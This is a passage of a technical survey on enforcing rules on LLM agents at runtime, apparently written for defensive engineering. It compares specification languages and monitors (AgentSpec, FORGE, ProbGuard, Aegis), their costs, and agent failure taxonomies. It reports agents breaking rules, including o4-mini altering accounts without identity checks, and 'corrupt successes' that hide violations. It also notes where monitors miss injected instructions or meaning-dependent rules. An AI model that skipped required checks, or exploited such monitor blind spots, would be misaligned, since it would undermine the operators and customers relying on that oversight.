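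The experiments cover only pairs of agents in a world that doesn't otherwise change, with reliable messages. The agents also share a goal, so the results don't show how language models behave when breaking a promise would benefit them.

### G2CP: commitments that the receiver can check

In *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026), agents help technicians diagnose faults in industrial machines. The agents exchange operations on a shared knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. For example, an agent asks another agent to start at part B-4521 and follow the links of type `addressed_by` for one step, instead of asking it to "find the repair procedure for the bearing".

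Each kind of message creates a commitment. An agent that receives a request commits to carrying out the operation and returning the result. An agent that reports a result commits to that result being in the graph. The receiver can check either commitment by repeating the operation and so detect a made-up result before relying on it.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared this with agents that exchange ordinary text, agents that exchange JSON, and a single agent, on 500 synthetic questions about a hydraulic press:

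| | Text | JSON | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Tokens per question | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |

On 21 real maintenance cases, G2CP diagnosed 18 correctly, compared with 11 for the agents that exchanged text.

G2CP differs from the text and JSON systems in more than message format, although Ben Khaled and Monticolo describe that as the only difference. G2CP also matches the names in a question to entries in the graph and selects the types of links to follow from a fixed list, whereas the prompts for the text and JSON agents tell them to query the graph themselves. Some of the improvement may come from this extra guidance. Ben Khaled and Monticolo do not report how often a receiver's check caught a broken commitment, so the effect of the commitments is unknown.

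Repeating an operation can confirm that a claim is in the graph, but not that it is true. One agent looks for patterns in past repairs and proposes new links based on them. If a part failed 20 times and the temperature was abnormal in 15 of those cases, it links the failure to abnormal temperature with a confidence of 0.75. Once that link is in the graph, any agent that cites it passes the check, even if the pattern was a coincidence.

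## What each language can and cannot express

The developers of these languages mostly chose examples that suit them. Six rules for the refund agent allow a fairer comparison:

- approval: the supervisor approves a refund before the agent pays it
- notice: the agent sends the customer a notice after every refund
- balance: the agent closes as many cases as it opens
- amount: a refund is no larger than the order with the same number
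- reviews: before a refund, the fraud team and the warehouse both review the same case, in either order
- truth: the explanation that the agent gives the customer is true.

A rule can be unenforceable at runtime for three reasons. The specification language may have no way to state it. A monitor may be unable to tell from an unfinished run whether the agent has broken it. Compliance may also depend on the meaning of a text, which a monitor cannot determine from the event's name and data alone.

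### AgentSpec: rules about one event

In the simplest kind of language, each rule concerns a single event. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give every rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The amount rule could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !within_order_total
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger can be a proposed tool call, a change in the environment, or the end of the task. The check is a list of predicates that a developer writes in Python. If all of them are true, the enforcement runs. It can stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider, or perform an action of its own.

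AgentSpec has no temporal operators. For a tool call, a predicate normally needs only the current state and the proposed call. The formal definition passes the whole run to each predicate, so a developer could write Python code that searches the run for an approval. But the Python code would then express the rule, and AgentSpec would only determine when to run it.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and self-driving software. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%), and the researchers, acting as the user, allowed 58 of the flagged programs as harmless. The paper reports "over 90%" flagged, which is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended bug. The robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks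 under AgentSpec, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

Rules about single events work well for these hazards because the danger is usually visible in the next action and the current state. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should stay dry, covered 96 of 250 hazardous tasks.

### Eight languages and six rules

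The table shows what each language can state, whether or not a monitor could enforce it.

| Language | Approval | Notice | Balance | Amount | Reviews | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call rules | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded | yes | if recorded | needs a judge |
| Finite-state protocols and session types | yes | yes | up to a limit | with guards | not "same case" | needs a judge |
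| Propositional temporal logic | yes | yes | up to a limit | no | not "same case" | needs a judge |
| First-order temporal logic | yes | yes | by case number | yes | yes | needs a judge |
| Trace expressions | yes | yes | yes | with parameters | with parameters | needs a judge |
| Causal logic over several agents | yes | no | if recorded | one case at a time | one case at a time | needs a judge |
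| Information protocols | yes | no | no extra closings | equal amounts only | yes | needs a judge |
| Commitments | no | yes | no missing closings | no | no | needs a judge |

"If recorded" means the rule can only read a value that other code has stored. For example, a per-call rule can check the approval if the supervisor's tool writes it into the order record. A rule triggered by the end of the task can look for a refund without a notice, and can even send the missing notice.

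The balance rule requires counting without a limit, which trace expressions can do and LTL cannot. First-order logic avoids the counting by referring to each case individually: ∀c. G(opened(c) → F closed(c)). *AgentLTL* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the agent must eventually close every file it opened. The first-order version is probably closer to what the shop wants, because the totals can match even when the agent closed one case twice and never closed another. A second formula can forbid closing a case twice.

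Information protocols and commitments together express the whole balance rule, but each expresses only half of it. With the case number as the key, an information protocol allows at most one closing message per opened case but does not require anyone to send it. A commitment obliges someone to close every opened case but does not forbid a second closing message.

Commitments cannot express the approval rule for a similar reason. A shop can commit to paying once the supervisor approves, but an early payment does not violate that commitment. Commitments also do not limit the amount. In Azorus, a refund must be at least as large as the payment to keep the commitment, so a refund of twice the payment would keep it too.

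Information protocols cannot express an upper limit on a payment. They allow only one value per identifier, so the agent has to pay exactly the amount the supervisor approved. Propositional logic cannot compare amounts either, so Xiao and colleagues leave the comparison to ordinary code. Agent-C reads the order from the shop's database and can compare the numbers in the rule itself.

For the two reviews, a finite-state protocol has to list both orders, and each additional review doubles the number of states. A trace expression can use a shuffle instead, and an information protocol makes both results `in` parameters of the payment. Causal logic suits this rule well because the fraud team and the warehouse work independently. However, a causal guard compares the latest values visible to it, so if the fraud team has already moved on to another case, the guard would block the payment even though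 the review was complete. Using a separate workflow run for each case avoids this problem.

### FORGE: conditions on the past

The amount rule still lets the agent pay two refunds of $30 on a $42 order. To forbid that, a rule has to add up earlier refunds. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can do this. Its policies use Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The approval rule could be

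`Deny(a) :- Refund(a, p), not Approved(p).`

This rule denies action a if it is a refund of proposal p and no fact shows that p was approved. Before an action runs, FORGE gives the Datalog engine facts about the action, the user's identity and everything that may have influenced the action. It gets these influences from an event graph, where an edge from one event to another means the second may depend on the first. Rules can be recursive. For example, an event is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event. On a finite set of facts, the engine always finishes and gives a single answer.

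Xiao and colleagues object that such a policy can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. FORGE therefore cannot state the notice rule directly. This does not limit its ability to block calls, because the decision to allow the next call can depend only on what has happened so far. A policy author can often rewrite a required follow-up as a condition on a later action. In a test with a coding assistant, FORGE's developers wanted a security scan after every edit, so their policy blocks the command that publishes the code until a passing scan covers each edit. The scan has to depend on the edit in the event graph, so a scan run before the edit does not count. Another rule blocks further edits once the unscanned changes total more than 1,000 lines.

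A shop could similarly forbid the agent from closing a case that contains a refund but no notice, but the agent could still leave the case open forever. Deadlines are also awkward to express, because Datalog has no built-in notion of time and the policy author has to manage timestamps by hand.

On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average success of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. The event graph's usefulness is clearer in a test where five agents researched the side effects of drugs. One agent needed a supervisor's approval in each session before it queried a government database. It made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and the system answered all 15 questions correctly in both settings.

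### What an unfinished run can settle

A monitor can detect a violation of the approval, amount or review rule when the agent requests the payment. Under the balance rule, it can detect an extra closing immediately but a missing one only when the session ends. The notice rule stays undecided until the session ends or a deadline passes. A more expressive language would not remove these delays, because the verdict depends on events that have not happened yet.

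ProbGuard estimates that future from earlier runs. Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, describe each moment of a run by a few true-or-false conditions and count how often one combination follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. With smoothing, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

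(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because no recorded run contained it.

Suppose the recorded sessions contain 20 moves out of the state "refund paid, no notice yet". In 16 cases the agent sent the notice, and in 4 it closed the session without one. If these are the only two possibilities, the estimated risk of a missing notice is (4 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 23%, so the probability of staying safe is 77%. If the shop's threshold is 90%, ProbGuard intervenes, for example by adding a warning to the model's prompt.

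The estimate is less certain than an ordinary verdict. Wang and Wei calculate that keeping the error within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for their household tasks, but they used 30 per task. Even with that many runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant. If the conditions leave out whether the customer has asked for written confirmation, for example, the model gives the same risk either way.

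In tests on self-driving software, the threshold made a large difference. At 30%, ProbGuard raised no false alarms, but in one scenario its warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. At 70%, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The household agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, showed a similar trade-off at a threshold of 90%:

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
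|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| warn the model | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning a related model while the agent runs. One use is to estimate whether a program-repair agent will ever find a fix, but the work is a proof of concept and its accuracy has not been measured.

### What a monitor can read without judging meaning

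The truth rule is easy to write as G(explained → accurate). A false explanation violates it as soon as the agent sends the message, so the monitor does not have to wait for the end of the run. Deciding whether `accurate` holds is the difficult part, because every language in the table can include that condition in a rule but cannot evaluate it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports four kinds of rule that ordinary program code could not enforce: rules about tone, made-up information, common sense, and the order of steps in a conversation. One rule of the last kind requires the agent to ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Any protocol language can state this order, but a monitor has to recognize in free text which question the agent is asking.

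A shop can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This check is precise, but it would frustrate customers who phrase the request differently. For explanations, as for the refund notice, the shop's code can fill in a fixed template with details from the payment record.

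FORGE can also call a language model as one of its predicates. In one test, a manager asked a personal assistant when an employee was free. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner, so the judge model rejected it. The second draft gave only the times. FORGE's developers acknowledge that any disclosure the judge misses is a privacy breach, and that its error rate under attack is unknown. The rest of the policy remains exact, but an error by the judge can make the decision wrong.

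### Have agents needed the more expressive languages?

Temporal logic dominates research on specifying agents' behaviour, according to Dantas and colleagues. But Hong and colleagues found little need for it in three benchmarks: τ²-bench, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Of 126 relevant requirements, code could enforce 93. Simple measures were enough for 88 of those, such as checking a call's arguments against the database or asking for confirmation with a fixed dialogue. The other five needed temporal logic or tracking how information flows, but were still simple. One blocks all other tools until the user has logged in.

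This count understates how much the rules depend on history. A check against the database can rely on earlier steps that the database has recorded, and a confirmation dialogue before a cancellation is an ordering rule built into the tool. FORGE blocked 246 calls on τ²-bench. Of these, 85 lacked an earlier verification, lookup or confirmation, and 15 tried to change an order that an earlier change had locked. The categories overlap, so at most 41% of the denials depended on earlier steps. None of the reported categories involved unlimited counting.

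Benchmarks may contain simple rules because simple rules are easy to score. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules and 24% gave only vague goals. Five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and four of those were about customer service. Benchmarks like τ²-bench also test one agent with one customer, so rules about simultaneous work are irrelevant. All five of the harder requirements came from the medical assistant, whose policy was generated for the study by a language model and an automated hazard analysis. That gives some support to the idea that ease of scoring keeps benchmark rules simple, although a hospital might write different rules.

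The clearest examples of a need for more expressive rules come from outside customer service. The coding assistant's publishing rule must track which scan covers which edit, and the drug researchers' approvals must belong to the right agent's session. In the ZipperGen example, the decision to merge a patch depends on which test reports have arrived. The languages' developers chose these examples, so the examples show that the need can arise but not how often.

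For a single refund agent, conditions on past events and their data can express the approval, amount and review rules. A payment tool that checks a well-kept database could enforce these rules too. Causal rules become useful when several agents work at once and no single database records the order of their actions. There is less reason to use unlimited counting, because rules that use case numbers usually express the intention better than rules that use totals.

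Judging meaning seems to be a more common obstacle than the limits of the language. Code could not enforce 33 of the 126 requirements, compared with five that needed a more expressive language. For example, FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but it accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, even one about another booking. Datalog could easily tie each confirmation to a booking number, but the monitor would first have to work out which booking the customer meant by "yes".

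## What enforcement costs in time, tokens and money

Most of these monitors check a tool call in a few milliseconds or less, while a language model usually takes seconds to respond. Enforcement adds significant time or expense mainly when it makes the model respond more often or makes the agent wait for a person.

### How the cost of a check grows

A finite automaton does about the same work at every event because it evaluates the predicates and follows one transition. The work in formula progression also stays about the same as long as the remaining formula stays small. For example, `Limit`, the rule that caps refunds at $42, is the same formula after every permitted payment. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe ContrAgent's work per event as independent of the length of the trace. Rules that follow individual refunds or cases are an exception, because the monitor needs a separate part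 for each open one.

Enforcing more rules does not always take longer. ContrAgent took a median of 0.10 ms per call on SOPBench with 38 to 65 contracts, but 0.16 ms on AgentDojo with 8 to 14. The AgentDojo contracts search earlier tool results for the target of each action, which probably takes longer than checking whether a tool has run.

Agent-C gives its solver, Z3, the whole trace at every call, so the formula gains a condition with each event. If Z3 started from scratch each time, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 events in a session of 40 calls, compared with 40 for an automaton. Kamath and colleagues use Z3's incremental mode, which reuses earlier results, so the work should grow more slowly.

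Ambiguous trace expressions take more computation to monitor because the monitor has to rewrite every candidate expression at each event. If each ambiguous event doubled the number of candidates, ten such events would turn one candidate into 1,024.

With Causal Past Logic, every message carries a vector clock and the latest known values, so the overhead depends on the number of participants. When Bollig increased the number of participants from 2 to 32 and kept the same 16 conditions, this data grew almost in proportion, from 1.1 to 17.0 KB per message, while the time to process an incoming message rose from 0.15 to 0.56 ms. With eight participants, going from 4 to 64 conditions increased the data from 1.9 to 14.1 KB per message. Bollig notes that the clock could leave out participants that don't appear in any formula, which would reduce the overhead in a large workflow with only a few rules.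 Only the monitors use this data, so it doesn't consume tokens.

### Measured delays

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured a monitor, Aegis, that runs as a separate server. Aegis modifies the agent's client library so that every tool call goes to this server first. The server extracts all text from the call's arguments, including nested ones, and compares it with 22 patterns for attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. It then applies the operator's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis checks the content of calls but not their order, so it could not enforce the refund protocol by itself.

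Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median of 8.3 ms, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 ms. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different values, including a median of 8.1 ms. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of the response time. A server in another data centre would add more network time.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues divide the overhead of a proxy monitor into forwarding each message, which a proxy cannot avoid, and checking it. They tested their session-type monitors on conventional web and email programs and found limited overhead. Forwarding probably explains much of the difference in overhead between Aegis and ContrAgent, which checks calls through hooks in the agent framework.

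The table collects the main measurements. Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec, Agent-C and DynaGuard on the same τ-bench tasks, with four H100 GPUs.

| System | Conditions | Time without it | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | median SOPBench task, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.96 s | 0.135 s | 7% |
| Procedure in the prompt | same | 1.96 s | 0.905 s | 46% |
| Second model as judge | same | 1.96 s | 1.34 s | 68% |
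| AgentSpec | average τ-bench task, Qwen3-32B | 333 s | 76 s | 23% |
| Agent-C | same | 333 s | 147 s | 44% |
| DynaGuard | same | 333 s | 161 s | 48% |
| Aegis | median call, local server | 1–30 s per model response | 8.3 ms | under 1% |
| ContrAgent, check only | median call, replayed AgentDojo runs | – | 0.16 ms | – |
| Causal Past Logic | one event in the code review example | – | 0.05–0.07 ms | – |

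Percentages are comparable only between rows with the same conditions. ContrAgent's 7% and Agent-C's 44% come from different tasks, models and hardware, so they do not show that ContrAgent would add only a sixth as much overhead under the same conditions. The last two rows cover only the monitor's own work. Bollig's times, for instance, leave out encoding and sending the messages. Xiao and colleagues also list approximate delays of 50 to 500 ms for other AgentDojo defenses, but they measured only ContrAgent themselves.

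### Why tasks slow down more than the checks suggest

ContrAgent adds 0.135 seconds to a SOPBench task. Checking a call takes 0.10 ms, so it would have to check about 1,400 calls to add that much time. Most of the added time therefore probably comes from something else, most likely the extra model response after a blocked call.

Similarly, Wang and colleagues put AgentSpec's overhead at milliseconds, but it added 76 seconds per task in the test by Kamath and colleagues. Some of the added time comes from doing the task properly, because an agent that can no longer skip the identity check has to ask the customer for an email address, wait for the answer and run the search.

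Agent-C's relative slowdown was larger with smaller models. On retail tasks, it slightly more than doubled the average time, from 130 to 272 seconds with Qwen3-14B and from 149 to 331 seconds with Qwen3-8B. It added between about 90 and 180 seconds for all three model sizes in both domains, which is a larger share of the total when the model is fast. These totals combine Z3's time with the time spent on regenerated text and extra turns, so it is unclear whether a faster solver would help much.

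A judge model also needs GPU memory. The agent used 81 GB with DynaGuard as the judge, 70 GB with Agent-C, and 68 GB without a guardrail.

### Tokens spent on rejected calls

Agent-C's token costs depend on whether it can backtrack or, as with closed models, has to resend the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen3-8B and counted the average tokens per invocation of the agent:

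| | Retail input | Retail output | Airline input | Airline output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 3,833 | 391 | 4,191 | 487 |
| Agent-C, backtracking | 4,156 | 359 | 3,885 | 415 |
| Agent-C, resending the prompt | 5,437 | 600 | 6,522 | 899 |

Backtracking cost about as much as running without a guardrail. Resending the prompt raised input tokens by 42% and output tokens by 53% on retail tasks, and by 56% and 85% on airline tasks. Agent-C discarded more than half of what the model wrote on airline tasks. A stronger model would probably waste less output, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than Qwen3 without a guardrail.

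Writing the rules into the prompt also uses tokens, and the operator pays for them on every model call, even in sessions where the agent would not have broken any rule. ContrAgent adds text to the conversation only when there is something to report, such as a blocked call.

### Concordat's bills

Sikaroudi compared the cost of the standard and Concordat agents on τ-bench's airline tasks, at list prices:

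| Run | Standard agent | Concordat agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, cooperative customers | $1.70 | $1.49 | −12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, customers who push back | $1.76 | $1.64 | −7% |
| gpt-4.1, customers who push back | $3.13 | $3.47 | +11% |

According to *Concordat*, the lower costs are consistent with sending fewer tool definitions per turn. With gpt-4.1, conversations under pressure were longer, and the extra length outweighed this saving. Sikaroudi does not say how much each effect changed the costs.

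The gpt-4.1 run's new instructions to ask reluctant customers again instead of transferring them may also have contributed, because a transfer saves tokens by ending the conversation early. A cheaper run is therefore not always better. The difference was also small, at less than one cent per task even with gpt-4.1.

### One call per turn and changing tool lists

Concordat's ban on parallel tool calls can add far more delay than its checks. A support agent might need the customer's profile, an order and its delivery status. The model could request all three in one response if parallel calls were allowed, but under the ban it needs three responses. The two extra responses add 2 to 60 seconds at the response times that Yuan and colleagues give. The provider also has to process the prompt two more times.

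A runtime could avoid most of this delay by accepting several calls at once but checking and running them one after another, updating the protocol state after each result. This would still prevent a double payment, because the monitor would record the first payment before checking the second.

Shortening the tool list may also save no money if the provider caches prompts, for the reason Ji gave against changing the list. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. A fully cached prompt of 10,000 tokens then costs as much as 1,000 full-price tokens. If the agent removes 1,000 tokens of tool definitions and the other 9,000 are no longer cached, that turn costs as much as 9,000 full-price tokens.

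How often a change to the tool list invalidates the cache depends on the protocol. The airline protocol changes the list only when a customer confirms and when they next send a message without a yes, so most turns could still use the cache. In Concordat's refund class, every successful call changes the list. Sikaroudi's figures do not separate cached from uncached tokens, so they do not show how much invalidation matters in practice. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting should avoid the problem.

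### Waiting for people

Human approval can take longer than everything else combined. Aegis pauses the agent while a reviewer considers a call, and polls for the decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. A supervisor who takes three minutes to decide delays the refund longer than 20,000 of Aegis's automatic checks would.

A shop can reduce this burden by asking for approval only when it matters. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent may send money to a family member without asking, but the user has to confirm a transfer to anyone else. The refund agent could similarly pay small amounts without a supervisor's approval if the shop accepts the risk. If approvals take hours, a five-minute limit would expire too soon, so the agent has to save its state and resume later.

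False alarms take up people's time too. Aegis flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries with an ordinary "or" condition that resembled an attack. At 10,000 calls a day, the same rate would produce 120 false alarms, or two hours of work if each took a minute to review. The operator can make exceptions for particular tools, but this reduces protection as well as false alarms.

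### Writing and maintaining the rules

Some protocols take little code. Sikaroudi's adapter for the airline tasks is about 120 lines long because τ-bench already labels the tools that change the database. Agent-C needs more preparation. Its retail rules can use 11 read-only functions, such as one that returns an order's owner, and the tools' developers have to write them and keep them correct.

Language models can draft rules, but people still have to look for missing ones. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. The rules had a precision of 96%, so they raised few false alarms, but a recall of 71%, so they missed more than a quarter of the hazards. For self-driving software, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules did so in all eight. Finding a missing rule is harder than correcting a drafted one,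 so using a model may save less time than it first appears.

Rules also need maintenance when tools change. If the shop renames `issue_refund`, a rule with the old name no longer applies to any call, and a monitor that allows calls by default would allow every refund. A new model that uses the same tools requires no changes to ContrAgent's contracts, whereas a shop that relies on a procedure in the prompt must retest whether the model follows it.

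## Failures in agent frameworks and which ones a protocol catches

How much enforcement helps depends on how agents fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A protocol monitor could have prevented at most about 40% of the failures recorded in MAST. About half depend on the meaning of a text or a task, which a monitor can't judge.

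### MAST: 14 failure modes in 1,642 traces

Six experts studied about 150 traces from frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which agents play roles in a simulated software company. They labelled whatever went wrong, without a fixed list of categories, and merged the labels into 14 failure modes. After several rounds of refining the definitions, annotators who labelled the same traces independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the experts was lower (kappa 0.77).

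The percentages below come from Cemri and colleagues. The grouping by what a monitor can do is not part of MAST, and some failure modes could reasonably go in a different group.

| A monitor can | Failure mode: the agent… | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| prevent it | repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| prevent it | doesn't recognize that the task is over | 12.4% |
| prevent it | checks the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
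| prevent it | restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| prevent it | acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| only detect it | ends the task too early | 6.2% |
| only detect it | loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| only detect it | withholds information from another agent | 0.85% |
| do neither | acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| do neither | disobeys the task description | 11.8% |
| do neither | checks the result wrongly | 9.1% |
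| do neither | drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| do neither | doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| do neither | ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |

The preventable failures (40% in total) all involve an event that a protocol can forbid. A monitor can reject a second identical call, allow no actions after a final state, or hold back a result until a test has run. The 40% is an upper limit because a monitor can require a check but can't ensure that it is thorough, and because some repetition is legitimate, such as asking again whether the supervisor has decided.

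The failures that a monitor can only detect (10%) involve something missing. If an agent stops early, the monitor can report it but can't make the agent continue, as with a missing refund notice. If the model loses its history, the monitor can use its own record to detect that the agent is verifying the same customer again, but it can't restore the model's context. The monitor can also lose its record, as llmcontract's first version did after a restart. It can detect withheld information only if the protocol requires a message containing that information.

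The remaining failures (50%) depend on meaning. A monitor would have to understand an agent's task to recognize that the agent has drifted from it. The injected instructions that got past ContrAgent without a malicious tool call did so for the same reason. A monitor can still sometimes block the consequences of such failures. If an agent reasons that it needs approval for a refund and then tries to issue the refund without it, the failure is a mismatch between reasoning and action under MAST, but a monitor can block the refund because it is premature.

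These percentages are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how often a run fails. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and newer ones probably fail in different proportions. The proportions also depend on the architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems in MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent has its own private context, repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations don't arise. These three modes make up 21% of MAST's failures, mostly in the preventable group. Other failures appear instead. For example, if no agent discovers that another one has the capability it needs, a monitor has nothing to block.

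Cemri and colleagues also changed ChatDev's protocol so that a run could end only after the agent playing the chief technology officer had confirmed that all review comments were resolved, with a limit on the number of rounds. The share of programming tasks solved rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, while a better prompt alone raised it to 34.4%. These percentages fit a set of 32 tasks, so ChatDev solved five more tasks with the new rule than in its original version, and two more than with the better prompt. The result is encouraging, but differences this small are weak evidence.

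### A wrong handoff between three agents

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a monitored system of three agents, taken from a tutorial for Google's Agent Development Kit. A main agent answers questions about the weather. It hands greetings to a second agent and farewells to a third. One temporal rule was

`xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather`

After control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the greeting, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent.

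With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, 10 runs produced no violations. The developer then gave the greeting and farewell roles to Llama 3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and 3 of 10 runs broke a rule. In the example shown, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. It told the user that it had no access to weather data, although the weather agent did. The monitor reported two violations for this one mistake because the second transfer to the greeting agent required another greeting, which the agent didn't give.

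The monitor found these errors without interpreting any text. But the difference between 0 and 3 failures in 10 runs could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21), and the rule for the third agent never applied because the test conversation contained no farewell. The monitor only raised alerts, though it could have blocked the wrong transfer because it received each call before the call ran. The study doesn't show whether Llama would have chosen the right agent after a block.

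### Deadlocks among identical agents

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured deadlocks with the classic dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, they all wait for the right one. In the experiment, copies of one model played all five philosophers and couldn't send each other messages. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes per setting.

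| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |

Random actions probably did well because they rarely coincide, while copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. The counts also include episodes that ran out of time. Claude did poorly when the philosophers took turns because it often just waited.

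Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the rules for Gemini, which had deadlocked most often. One round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 87%. With three rounds, none of 20 episodes ended in deadlock. A prompt that told neighbouring philosophers to reach for their forks in different orders also reduced the rate to zero. They conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. This overstates the result, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different rates under the same rules.

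A second study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), found a similar spread. Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes, with or without additional reinforcement learning, while four closed models each deadlocked in less than 54%.

A monitor that checks each agent separately would miss such a deadlock, because picking up a free fork is always allowed. But it can enforce the order in which agents take locks. Suppose a support agent locks the order record and waits for the customer's account, while a payment agent has locked the account and waits for the order record. If a monitor rejects any attempt to lock the account before the order record, this circular wait can't occur. The prompt worked in Gemini's 20 episodes, but a monitor would not depend on the model following it. ZipperGen's projection rules out deadlocks in a workflow's messages,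 but it does not control locks that agents take inside an action.

### Endless loops

Agents can also stay busy without finishing. *CoAgent* (2026) analyses systems in which agents write directly to shared data and are notified when another agent changes something they rely on. Suppose one agent calculates the refund from the restocking fee, and another calculates the fee from the refund. Each change makes the other agent revise its value, so neither value ever settles, even though each write may be permitted on its own. These agents lack a precedence rule to decide whose value stands, which Langshaw's rankings provide.

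In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit. Their analysis tool reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those searched. The true share may be higher, because the tool looks only for loops that are visible in the code's structure and excludes agents that keep trying different things without making progress. The study does not show how often these loops have run out of control.

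Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but according to Hou and colleagues, developers leave these limits out, set them wrongly or place them outside the loop that needs them. In one project, the code that connects the agent to a model contains its own loop. Whenever the model requests a web search, this code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. Only the model's output can end the loop, and the conversation grows with each round.

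A protocol can easily include a limit such as "at most 20 model calls", but the monitor has to count the calls inside the loop. If it counted only the outer agent's turns, it would treat all the repeated calls in this project as one turn.

### Successes that hide violations

A benchmark that scores only the final state can give the same score to agents that fail in very different ways. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, tries to distinguish these failures by using a language model to extract rules from the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, then making further model calls to check the finished trace against those rules. Each trace takes about nine calls and 139 seconds, and costs about two cents.

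Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 had similar success rates (41%, 39% and 38%) on a selection of τ²-bench conversations. But only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, and it did so seven times. A monitor with a simple ordering rule would have blocked all seven changes.

AgentPex also flags behavior that doesn't violate the shop's rules. In one successful conversation, it flagged the agent for not reloading two reservations after cancelling them. The reloading step came from a plan that AgentPex itself had predicted for the task.

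*Beyond Task Completion* calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but the agent broke a rule, misinformed the customer or failed to address the customer's request. GPT-5 judged the transcripts and classed 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs as corrupt, depending on the agent's model and the domain. Excluding these runs lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which moved Mistral below Kimi in the ranking.

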